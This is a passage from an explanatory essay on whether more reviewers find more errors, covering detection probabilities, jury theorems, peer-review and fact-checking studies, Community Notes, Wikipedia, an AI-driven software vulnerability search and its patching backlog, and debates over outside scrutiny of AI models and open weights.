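It is also easy to put the wrong number of people into the formula. Suppose the official's agency publishes the summary and 10,000 people download it, but only five are epidemiologists who read the underlying evaluation closely. The number to use is five, not 10,000. If each epidemiologist has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that the evaluation compared a hard winter with a mild one, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If only a quarter of those who notice would write to the agency, each epidemiologist's chance of reporting the problem is 7.5 per cent,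 and the chance of at least one report is 32 per cent. If the agency acts on half the problems reported to it, the chance of a correction is 16 per cent.

### What false alarms cost

Reviewers also flag correct claims. Suppose an AI-written report contains 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong, and ten reviewers independently read all of it. Each reviewer flags a wrong claim with probability 0.3 and a correct one with probability 0.05. An editor must then decide how many flags a claim needs before a specialist checks it.

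| Flags required | Wrong claims caught (of 20) | Right claims flagged (of 980) | Claims to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 393 | 413 |
| 2 | 17 | 84 | 101 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 | 24 |

(The columns are rounded separately.) If a single flag is enough, the reviewers catch nearly every error, but the specialist has to check more than two fifths of the report. If two flags are required, the reviewers miss between two and three more errors, and the specialist makes about 311 fewer checks, or roughly 130 fewer for each additional error missed. That would be a reasonable trade-off if the errors were in publication dates, but not if they were in drug doses.

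Adding reviewers without changing the rule makes the problem worse. With 50 reviewers and a single-flag rule, the specialist would have to check about 925 of the 1,000 claims, so the flags would save little work. If the editor required eight flags instead, the 50 reviewers would catch almost all 20 errors and raise only about three false alarms. A large crowd can therefore be very accurate, but someone has to collect and count its flags. The reviewers also have to make their mistakes independently. If a true claim sounds absurd to most people, most reviewers will flag it, and requiring eight flags won't prevent the false alarm.

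Hostile reviewers take up even more of specialists' time. In 2009, after someone stole and published emails from climate researchers, critics demanded that climate scientists release all their software. In *Do many eyes make all bugs shallow* (2009), a software researcher doubted that this would improve the software's quality. One reader hoped that a large enough crowd of "alarmists", sceptics and deniers would find almost every problem. The researcher answered that political attackers want to score points in front of an audience, not find the truth. Another reader thought that only the technical merit of a criticism mattered, not the critic's motives. That is right about any single error, which is just as real if an enemy finds it, but motives do affect how many of a critic's objections turn out to be worth a specialist's time.

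### Searching and voting

Raymond's better explanation for Linus's Law was that a larger crowd is more likely to include someone whose skills match the problem. He also cited what he called the Delphi effect, in which the average opinion of many equally expert observers is more reliable than the opinion of one observer picked at random. But programmers do not find bugs by averaging their opinions. One person who correctly identifies a faulty line has found the bug, even if 49 others see nothing wrong.

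Psychologists had described this kind of success decades earlier. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) re-examined an experiment often cited as evidence that discussion makes groups better at solving problems than individuals, and showed that its results could have come from differences in ability alone. In the simplest case, a group solves a problem whenever at least one member can, which gives the same formula as for finding errors. In *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, Hoppe explains that such a model provides a baseline for judging real groups. If five people each have a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, at least one of them should succeed 83 per cent of the time. A committee of five such people that succeeds 70 per cent of the time would do better working separately and comparing answers.

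Voting follows a different rule, which the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. If the voters judge independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. For 11 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, one adds up the chances that 6, 7 and so on up to 11 of them are right:

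$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{11-k}\approx 0.75$$

The term in brackets is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. The majority is right 75 per cent of the time, more often than any one voter. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right just 25 per cent of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that figure further. Voters who do worse than a coin toss therefore make the group less accurate, whereas a person who searches for errors can be useful with a 5 per cent success rate.

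Voters are seldom independent, even if they never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that they usually share evidence, concepts and methods, so the same misleading document can lead many of them to the same mistake. Suppose the evidence is sound in three quarters of cases and misleading in the rest. Each voter is right 70 per cent of the time when it is sound and 30 per cent when it is misleading, which averages 60 per cent. A majority of 11 voters is then right in 71 per cent of cases and a majority of 101 in 75 per cent, and no larger crowd can do better. If the voters were independent and each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 would be right in 98 per cent of cases.

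Condorcet's two assumptions, that voters are competent and that they judge independently, are hard to satisfy together. Across all cases the voters are competent, but their mistakes coincide because they share the same evidence. If we consider only the cases where that evidence is misleading, they may well judge independently, but they are no longer competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) replaced the assumptions with weaker ones and proved a more modest theorem, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

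The choice of model depends mainly on whether other people can confirm an error once someone points it out. If they can, the task is a search. For example, anyone with access to a library can confirm that a cited article does not exist, so one report is enough to start a check. Voting would work poorly here. If 11 reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of spotting an invented citation, at least one will spot it 98 per cent of the time, but a majority will spot it only 8 per cent of the time.

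Voting suits questions where competent people have to weigh the same evidence and nobody can prove the answer, such as whether a programme with mixed results deserves another year. A single objection means little in these cases, because if 11 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, at least one will almost always disagree with the correct answer.

The official should not ask forty colleagues to vote on whether home visits caused the fall in admissions. Most people credit a programme when admissions fall after it begins, so her colleagues could easily be right less than half the time. She would do better to ask them what else might explain the fall. If one of them mentions the mild winter, an epidemiologist can investigate that explanation using the weather records.

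### Why more people may not help

When many people could check something, each may assume that others have done so. The title of *Linus's Bystanders* alludes to the bystander effect, in which people in a crowd are less likely to help because each expects someone else to. If ten people have access to a document and each has a one in two chance of reading it carefully, five will do so on average. The average is still five if 500 people have access but each has only a one in 100 chance. The effect is weaker where people have their own reasons to check, as programmers do when a bug interrupts their work. Elsewhere, an organisation can assign people to specific pages and publish a record of who has checked what. A reader who sees that nobody has checked the table on page 12 then has more reason to check it herself.

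Robert Glass, the best-known critic of Linus's Law, listed it among the fallacies in his book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*. *Do many eyes make all bugs shallow* summarizes his objections as follows. He argued that the depth of a bug has nothing to do with how many people look for it, that studies show the benefit of adding reviewers falls off quickly after the first three or four, and that there is no evidence that open-source software has fewer bugs. In a review of the book, Petersen stresses that Glass called the claim about eyeballs unproven but did not call open-source software worse.

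The objection about depth is mostly about wording, since Raymond meant that a bug is shallow *to* whoever has the right skills. Diminishing returns are a more serious problem, but how soon they set in depends on *p*, the chance that one person finds a given fault. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the detection formula to 11 studies in which specialists or test users looked for faults in the design of computer and telephone systems. On average *p* was about 31 per cent, though it ranged from 12 to 58 per cent between studies. At 31 per cent, four people find 77 per cent of the faults and a fifth adds only 7 percentage points. At 5 per cent, the fifth person still adds about 4 points, nearly as many as the first person's 5.

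Nielsen and Landauer also estimated that, in a medium-sized example project, four evaluators gave the most benefit per dollar, but adding more was worth the cost up to the sixteenth. Glass's point about three or four reviewers can therefore be true even when many more are worth paying for. In one of the 11 studies, 15 people tested a set of office programs and encountered 145 faults, 76 of which affected only one person. According to the fitted formula, four testers would have found about 40 per cent of all the faults.

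Malicious people can also take advantage of openness. Microsoft's *Given enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow true or false* warns that some contributors to open-source software plant bugs in it. Others can read the code to find weaknesses and exploit them. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. If a program has 20 flaws and the defenders have a 92 per cent chance of finding each, they have only about a one in five chance of finding every one. However, attackers can often find weaknesses without the code, and secrecy also keeps out friendly reviewers. The risk is small for an evidence summary, since readers who discover a false figure in it gain no power over anyone. It is more serious for AI systems whose weights anyone can download.

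Finally, public attention is very uneven. *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code* calls it a fallacy to think that people will look at a program just because they can. A study of about 160,000 projects on the software site SourceForge, cited in *Do many eyes make all bugs shallow*, found that a quarter involved only one person, as either developer or user. The post predicts a similar pattern in climate software, where the big models already had hundreds of developers but most small data-analysis scripts would never attract a second reader, whether or not they were open.

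Suppose 1,000 AI-written summaries contain one error each, and volunteers can do 1,000 reviews, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding the error. If every summary gets one review, the volunteers find about 300 errors. If ten popular summaries get 50 reviews each and the other 500 reviews go to 500 of the rest, they find about 160. Extra reviews of popular summaries still have some value, because an error there can mislead more people. But popularity doesn't guarantee that errors are found, as programmers learned from Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. One remedy, suggested by the title of a blog post about Heartbleed, *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, is to pay people to look where volunteers don't.

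### Openness as a deterrent

A weaker version of the many-eyes argument does not require many people to look. Someone who knows that outsiders could inspect her work has a reason to be careful before she releases it. Suppose a consultant can save £2,000 worth of time by not checking the citations in an AI-written report, but would lose a £100,000 contract if anyone discovered that some were invented. If she cares only about money, she will check them as long as she thinks the chance of discovery is above 2 per cent. Inspectors who caught 3 per cent of careless reports would find very few of the errors, but the risk of being caught could still persuade her to remove most of hers before release.

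Deterrence works only if the producer expects that somebody might look, has something to lose, and is able to prevent the errors. Fear of exposure can make the consultant open all her references, but it will not help her notice a mild winter if she has no training in epidemiology. The deterrent acts on the people and companies that publish AI output, who can lose contracts and reputations. It has little effect if they publish anonymously or produce so many reports that no single failure matters to them.

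Openness could also make producers less careful if they release work early and rely on the public to find the mistakes. Raymond recommended early release for software, where users could expect a corrected version within days and those who didn't want the risk could choose a stable version. Readers of an evidence summary rarely have that choice.

Counting the errors that outsiders find cannot show whether the prospect of public scrutiny deters authors from making errors, because if it does, there are fewer to find. A better test would be to tell a random half of a group of authors that their work and its sources will be public, then have the same specialists count the errors in everyone's work before anyone else sees it.

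## Whether more reviewers find more errors: software, peer review and crowds

Software projects, scientific journals and social media platforms all rely on other people to find errors, and researchers have measured how well this works. Apart from a recent AI search for software flaws, the reviewers in these studies were human, and nearly everything they reviewed was also written by humans.

### More developers, more vulnerabilities

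Meneely and Williams (2009) tested Linus's Law on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that Raymond had offered as evidence for the law. They asked whether code that many developers had worked on was more or less secure. Meneely and Williams (2010) then extended the study to newly discovered Linux vulnerabilities (errors that an attacker could exploit) and two more programs, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark.

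Meneely's thesis, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives the updated figures. Developers had changed 10,454 files of the kernel in the 16 months before its release, and 284 of those files later turned out to be vulnerable. Among files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4 per cent were vulnerable, compared with 2.9 per cent of the rest. The 2.9 per cent must be slightly too high, because only 2.7 per cent of all the files were vulnerable, but the contrast is still very large. In PHP and Wireshark, too, more developers had worked on the vulnerable files than on the others.

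The study counted the people who changed each file, not those who read it, which weakens its apparent evidence against Linus's Law. Every change can introduce an error, and developers had changed the vulnerable kernel files 14 times on average, compared with 4 times for the others. Long and difficult files probably attract more developers and contain more errors, and the comparison did not adjust for length. The study could also count only discovered vulnerabilities, so if people look harder at busy files, those files will appear less secure than neglected ones with just as many errors.

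In a later study of reviewers, *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more people had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even when file size was taken into account. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed a vulnerability. The first result may only mean that projects assign more reviewers to code they already consider risky. The second suggests that competence matters, since a reviewer who has never dealt with a security flaw may not recognise one.

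### Popular projects fix more bugs

The best-known result in favour of Linus's Law comes from Amit and Feitelson (2020), in *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric*. They studied projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and estimated what share of the changes to each project were bug fixes. A program searched the developers' descriptions of their changes for words such as "bug" and "failure". It recognised 84 per cent of real fixes and wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of other changes, so the researchers corrected for both kinds of error:

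$$\text{share of fixes} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - 0.042}{0.84 - 0.042}$$

If the program flags 30 per cent of a project's changes, for example, the formula gives a share of about 32 per cent.

Amit and Feitelson then took six organisations and communities known for high standards and compared their most popular projects with the rest. They measured popularity by stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow.

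| Organisation or community | Popular projects | Share of fixes | Other projects | Share of fixes | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 | 0.32 | 66 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Facebook | 9 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.27 | 12% |
| Apache | 10 | 0.37 | 35 | 0.26 | 44% |
| Angular | 3 | 0.49 | 32 | 0.37 | 34% |
| Kubernetes | 3 | 0.21 | 3 | 0.16 | 35% |
| Tensorflow | 5 | 0.26 | 26 | 0.20 | 32% |

The popular projects had the higher rate in all six cases. Amit and Feitelson thought it unlikely that these organisations' most important projects had worse code than their other projects, so they concluded that larger communities were finding more of the bugs.

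The number of fixes depends on how many bugs the code has and what share of them people find. If people find 30 per cent of the bugs in a project with 100, they make 30 fixes, the same number as if they find half the bugs in a project with 60. Elsewhere in the same paper, Amit and Feitelson treat a high rate of fixes as a sign of *poor* code, and they find lower rates in projects with fewer developers. Their reading of the popular projects therefore depends on the code having been equally good to begin with. Popular projects may also be larger and change faster, which would create more bugs. Even if more bug reports explain the difference, the reports may come from people who ran the programs without reading the code.

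The paper's evidence from projects that suddenly lost their core developers is a little more persuasive, because it compares each project with itself. The share of fixes fell by 5 percentage points when those developers left. The code is unlikely to have improved at that moment, so people were probably finding fewer of its bugs. But those projects lost the people who knew the code best, so the result is not evidence about the value of a large crowd.

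### Heartbleed and the flaws that people had missed

The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, open-source software that encrypts traffic for a large part of the web. Anyone could read the code, yet *Are All Bugs Shallow?* notes that the flaw went undetected for about two years. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation behind OpenSSL, wrote in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014) that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and had only one full-time developer. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, told a conference that in such cases "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015). Too few people had examined the code, although access and repair were both adequate. Once researchers reported the flaw in April 2014, the project released a fix within about a week.

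In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for much longer than Heartbleed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. So a lack of attention, which explains Heartbleed, cannot explain the FFmpeg flaw. The people and testing tools that examined the code apparently shared a blind spot, and more reviewers of the same kind might have missed the flaw too.

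Carlini and colleagues also organised the search in a way that dealt with the bystander problem. They had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw, then started separate runs on different files, beginning with the most promising. They used a final run to check whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. People could have divided the files in the same way, but few projects could pay a thousand people to do it.

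The final run used the same model, so it may have had the same blind spots as the other runs. But for many of the flaws, a separate program could detect the faulty use of memory when the software ran, so false alarms were unlikely. There is no comparable test for checking evidence summaries.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give companies and maintainers (the people who look after open-source programs) access to the model before others had anything similar. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May 2026 the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in them and rated 6,202 as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (91 per cent) were real, but that only 1,094 (62 per cent) were serious. These figures come from Anthropic, which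 chose and paid for much of the checking.

Far fewer of the flaws had been repaired, which is the last step. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives June figures for flaws of every severity, and an Anthropic dashboard (2026) has newer ones.

| All severities | June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
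|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog almost tripled, because Anthropic sent between six and seven new reports for every new patch. Anthropic may have missed some patches, since maintainers do not always announce them. In May it also pointed out that many flaws were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually have before details become public, but by November the oldest reports had passed that limit.

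VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public register. The security company compares this with the 37,966 findings that Anthropic claims. That makes the result look worse than it is, because nobody had yet confirmed most of those findings or reported them to a maintainer. But VulnCheck also found that 2,073 of the 7,349 findings in the register (28 per cent) were duplicates or had since been withdrawn. It asks how Anthropic accounted for these when it claimed that 94 per cent of its findings were real.

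Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports because they needed time to write patches. Others asked for everything in bulk, and Anthropic sent them nearly 5,000 reports that no person had checked. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had analysed 34 and decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Six described real but minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in October that its capacity to validate findings was a bottleneck. Volunteers who receive unchecked findings have to validate them before they can repair anything.

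Organisations with paid staff have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a related Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic says this was largely because they were repairing their own code. The volunteers may be just as skilled, but they have less time and owe nothing to the companies that use their programs for free.

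Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, the company contacts a project before sending it many findings and tries to agree on a pace the maintainer can manage. Under the policy, it also includes a possible patch, labelled with its provenance, when its tools produce one. The patch saves the maintainer some writing, but she still has to decide whether it is safe.

Outsiders can't verify most of the results. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the data "fishy", objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents describing several undisclosed findings, so that Anthropic can later prove it had written them by April. But a hash doesn't show that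 a flaw is real or serious, and for now only people who have the details can judge that.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Peer review avoids two weaknesses of open-source software, because an editor asks particular people to read a manuscript and has to decide what to do with their comments. Researchers have measured how many errors reviewers find by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers mentioned.

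In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied each mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group, which did not know it was in an experiment, found about as few as the others.

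Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported a larger trial at the same journal in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers reporting randomised trials. The experiment had 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, reviewers found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

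The reviewers most often noticed that the randomisation was biased, meaning that something other than chance had influenced which patients received the treatment. More than 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection mentioned this, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others. A reviewer who finds such a serious flaw may see no need to list the rest, so the counts probably understate what some reviewers noticed.

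Between the first and second papers, one group of reviewers attended a workshop, another received a self-study package, and a control group had no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the trial, shows that on the second paper the self-study group found 3.1 major errors on average, the workshop group 3.0 and the control group 2.1. Six months later, on the third paper, the benefit had disappeared. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three others and found that training did not improve the quality of reviewers' reports. But the four trials' results varied considerably, and the pooled result was imprecise. The quality ratings also covered each report as a whole, so they might have missed a small gain in the number of errors found.

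A reviewer who finds 2.6 of nine major errors has an average chance of 29 per cent of finding any one of them. If all the errors were equally hard to find and reviewers worked independently, the detection formula would give these results:

| Reviewers | Major errors found by at least one, of nine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 8.7 |

The real gain would be smaller, because several reviewers would notice the biased randomisation and they might all miss another error. But journals usually send a paper to only two or three people, so another competent reader should still find quite a lot. The main obstacle is reviewers' time. Untrained reviewers in the trial spent about 108 minutes on a paper, so ten would need about 18 hours in total, and journals already have trouble finding two reviewers.

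The planted errors were all visible in the manuscript. Reviewers rarely receive the underlying data, so even ten of them could miss a result that the authors had invented or copied from the wrong experiment. Rejecting a manuscript doesn't necessarily correct its errors, since the authors can send the same version to another journal.

If epidemiologists reviewing the home-visit evaluation did as well as these reviewers, each would have a 29 per cent chance of noticing the problem with the two winters. With three epidemiologists, the chance that at least one would notice it is 64 per cent. The official's colleagues would probably do worse, because these reviewers were doctors and scientists whom a leading medical journal had chosen.

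### Lay people and professional fact-checkers

Fact-checking organisations also have too few experts to check all the material. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether lay people could do part of the work. They used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated how accurate the articles seemed. The lay raters saw only the headline and opening sentence and did no research.

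The researchers averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. With ten to twenty people in a group, the averages agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But the correlation among the fact-checkers was only 0.62, and they gave the same verdict on about half the articles, so matching them is a less demanding standard than being right.

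Averaging ratings reduces errors that differ from person to person. If individual ratings on a seven-point scale typically miss the right answer by 1.6 points in either direction, the average of 16 independent ratings misses it by about 0.4, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that people share, so if Democrats tend to rate a story one point too low, the average rating from a thousand Democrats will still be too low. Adding as many Republicans who rate it one point too high cancels the error, so the balance of the group can matter more than its size.

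Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result in *Moderating with the Mob*. They had ordinary people and professional fact-checkers assess 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple averages nor machine-learning models based on the crowd's answers matched the professionals. Both methods worked best when the researchers used only the answers of people who knew a lot about politics. The choice of stories may explain some of the difference between the studies, since a headline that Facebook has already flagged as suspicious may be easier to judge than breaking news.

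The method is cheap, and Allen and colleagues put its cost at about $0.90 per story, according to MIT News. But the researchers paid people to rate particular stories. David Rand, a co-author, told ZME Science that on a real platform he worried less about zealots than about nobody bothering to rate anything.

### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, relies on volunteers. In its Community Notes system, users write short corrections to posts and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X does not simply publish the notes with the most votes, because a large political group could then promote whatever it liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the alternative in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name. A model predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n*:

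$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

μ is the average rating on the whole site, and *i*ᵤ measures how generously the user generally rates notes. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ captures agreement due to a shared viewpoint, which the system infers from past ratings without asking anyone about politics. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, measures the note's helpfulness to people of different viewpoints. X shows the note if *i*ₙ is about 0.4 or more and enough people have rated it.

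In a simplified case, ratings run from 0 to 1 with an average μ of 0.3, half the users have a viewpoint of +1 and half have −1, and nobody is unusually generous. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the note's average is 0.5, so its own score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and X does not show it. If both sides rate a note 0.8, its score is 0.5 and X shows it. Even if the side that rated the first note 1 had ten times as many members, its votes alone would mostly raise the viewpoint term, not the note's score.

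The notes that pass this test seem to be accurate, at least on Covid vaccines. Matthew Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, examined 205 published notes on the subject and judged 97.5 per cent entirely accurate. About half the notes cited highly credible sources. The volunteers could look up public sources before writing, which the lay raters of headlines could not do.

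The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than 10 per cent. For notes in English, the share fell from 9.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.9 per cent in early 2025. Many of the unpublished notes were presumably wrong, unnecessary or duplicates, so these figures don't show what share of good corrections was lost. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, came closer to measuring that in 2024. It collected 283 misleading posts about the US election for which somebody had proposed an accurate note, and found that in 74 per cent of cases X was not showing the note to all users. Raters with opposing views may find it hardest to agree on such posts, so the rule that protects readers from partisan notes can also suppress correct ones.

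Notes that do appear often come late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts and estimated how they would have spread without a note. After a note appeared, users reposted the post about 46 per cent less than they otherwise would have, but over the post's whole life the reduction was only about 11 per cent. This implies that roughly three quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

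Since July 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, while people still decide which ones to publish. An AI system could draft a note within minutes, but the note would still have to wait for enough people with different views to rate it. If AI systems write many more notes than people can rate, X will have the same problem as the open-source maintainers.

### Wikipedia

Nearly anyone can correct a Wikipedia article at once. In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P. D. Magnus tested how quickly editors do so by inserting 36 small false claims into articles about dead philosophers. Editors removed between a third and a half within 48 hours, after which Magnus removed the rest. Editors might soon have removed some of those too. But the false claims were about well-known philosophers, and errors in obscure articles may survive for years.

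Kittur and Kraut (2008), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia*, tracked changes in the quality ratings of Wikipedia articles. Adding editors improved an article only if they coordinated their work in a suitable way, and otherwise made it worse. When there were many editors, it helped if a few of them did most of the work and gave the article its structure. Discussion on the article's talk page helped small groups but did not have the same benefit for large ones.

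Kittur and Kraut did not assign editors to articles, so they could not rule out other causes, such as a controversy that attracts many editors and also damages an article. Their result fits Raymond's own view that finding errors is easier to divide among many people than writing is. The quality ratings also covered much more than factual errors, so an article's rating could fall because it became less readable, even as its facts improved.

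### Comparing the three fields

The number of reviewers explains the results less well than what they could examine, how independent they were and who had a duty to act.

| | What reviewers could check | Whether they worked independently | Who had a duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source code, human reviewers | The whole program, by reading or running it | Partly, as many used the same tools | Maintainers, often unpaid |
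| Open-source code, AI search | The whole program | Separate runs of one model | The same maintainers |
| Peer review | The manuscript, but rarely the data | Mostly | The editor, before publication |
| Lay ratings of news | A headline and opening sentence | Yes, with political balance | Nobody |
| Community Notes | The post and any public source | Partly, with a rule requiring agreement across viewpoints | X, but only after enough users agree |
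| Wikipedia | The article and its sources | No, editors saw each other's changes | Nobody in particular, though anyone could |

An AI-written evidence summary is most like a journal manuscript, because people cannot run it to see whether it fails. Three epidemiologists who separately read the home-visit evaluation alongside the admissions data would probably find more of its faults than forty officials who rated how convincing the summary sounded. The agency would also need to give one person the time and authority to correct the summary and tell everyone who had already used it.

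## Outside and public scrutiny of AI systems and their output

Three epidemiologists might get the official's summary corrected, but the system that wrote it could keep crediting programmes with the effects of mild winters in its other summaries. To prevent that, somebody has to examine the system. Most people outside the company that built it can only ask it questions and read the answers, and researchers disagree about how many of them should be able to see more.

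### The case for letting more people look

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, applied the many-eyes argument to AI models in reply to a proposal that governments license the most powerful ones. He argued that people who hold a complete model can retrain it and study its internals, whereas customers see only what the company's service lets through. If a few companies keep the best models to themselves, everyone else depends on those companies to notice threats. Open models would let experts in computer security, biological weapons and other fields look for dangers and prepare defences. Howard expected this to work because most people don't want to harm others, and because openness had worked for web servers, operating systems and Wikipedia. He added that open source is "not a silver bullet" and still requires cooperation and careful study.

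More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took a similar view at the Columbia Convening, a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports their conclusion that openness can make AI safer by enabling independent scrutiny and by letting people in different places and cultures deal with problems themselves. In one of their examples, a tester needs the probability that a harmful-text filter assigns to each text to see how the filter balances missed cases against false alarms, but some commercial services return only a verdict. The participants also admitted gaps, such as a shortage of safety tests in different languages. The organisers had earlier coordinated an open letter calling openness "an antidote not a poison", so the report is better evidence of what supporters of openness want than of whether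 openness makes AI safer.

A third version of the case does not require anyone to publish a model. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues argued in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) that outsiders can verify what developers claim and find problems that developers missed. They compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. They argued that outside scrutiny works only if the scrutineers have access, independence, resources and expertise. The scrutineers must also actively search for problems instead of working through a checklist, and the effort must be in proportion to the risk. These requirements overlap with the conditions for the many-eyes argument, but none of them requires many people.

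### Flaws in released weights

Howard wrote that models are "just software". In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) agreed that openness had done more good than harm for most software and most AI up to then. But they thought some future models would be too dangerous to release, partly because a model's weights differ from a program's code in ways that affect each stage of repair.

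A programmer can often find the faulty line by reading the code, but a researcher who has a model's weights must run experiments to find out what the model does, and even then may not discover why. Repair is also less certain, because a software patch usually removes a fault completely, while retraining a model may only make a failure rarer.

The corrected version also has to reach users. Suppose the developer retrains the official's system so that it no longer confuses mild winters with successful programmes. If forty authorities use it through the developer's website, they can all have the new version the next day. If they have downloaded the weights, each must install the new version itself, and the developer cannot make them do so or recall the old one. Users of ordinary software have a reason to install a patch because it protects them, but a safety update to an AI model often removes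 an ability, and the people most likely to misuse that ability have the strongest reason to keep the old version.

Downloaded weights help anyone checking a claim because they stay the same. A reviewer can rerun the exact version that wrote a summary, whereas a company can change the model on its website without telling anyone.

This advantage probably outweighs the risk for a system that only writes evidence summaries, but it may not for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. Howard replied that determined groups would get such models anyway, by stealing them or by spending around $100 million to train their own. Seger and colleagues accepted part of this. They expected frequent leaks and noted that the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers. Publishing a model helps attackers less if they can already obtain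 it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many attackers could get a model only if it were published, and whether defenders can turn what they learn into protection that other people will install. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that openness tends to favour attackers as models improve.

### Levels of access

Between a public website and published weights there are several intermediate arrangements. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out what each allows a reviewer to do. Applied to the official's system, their categories look like this:

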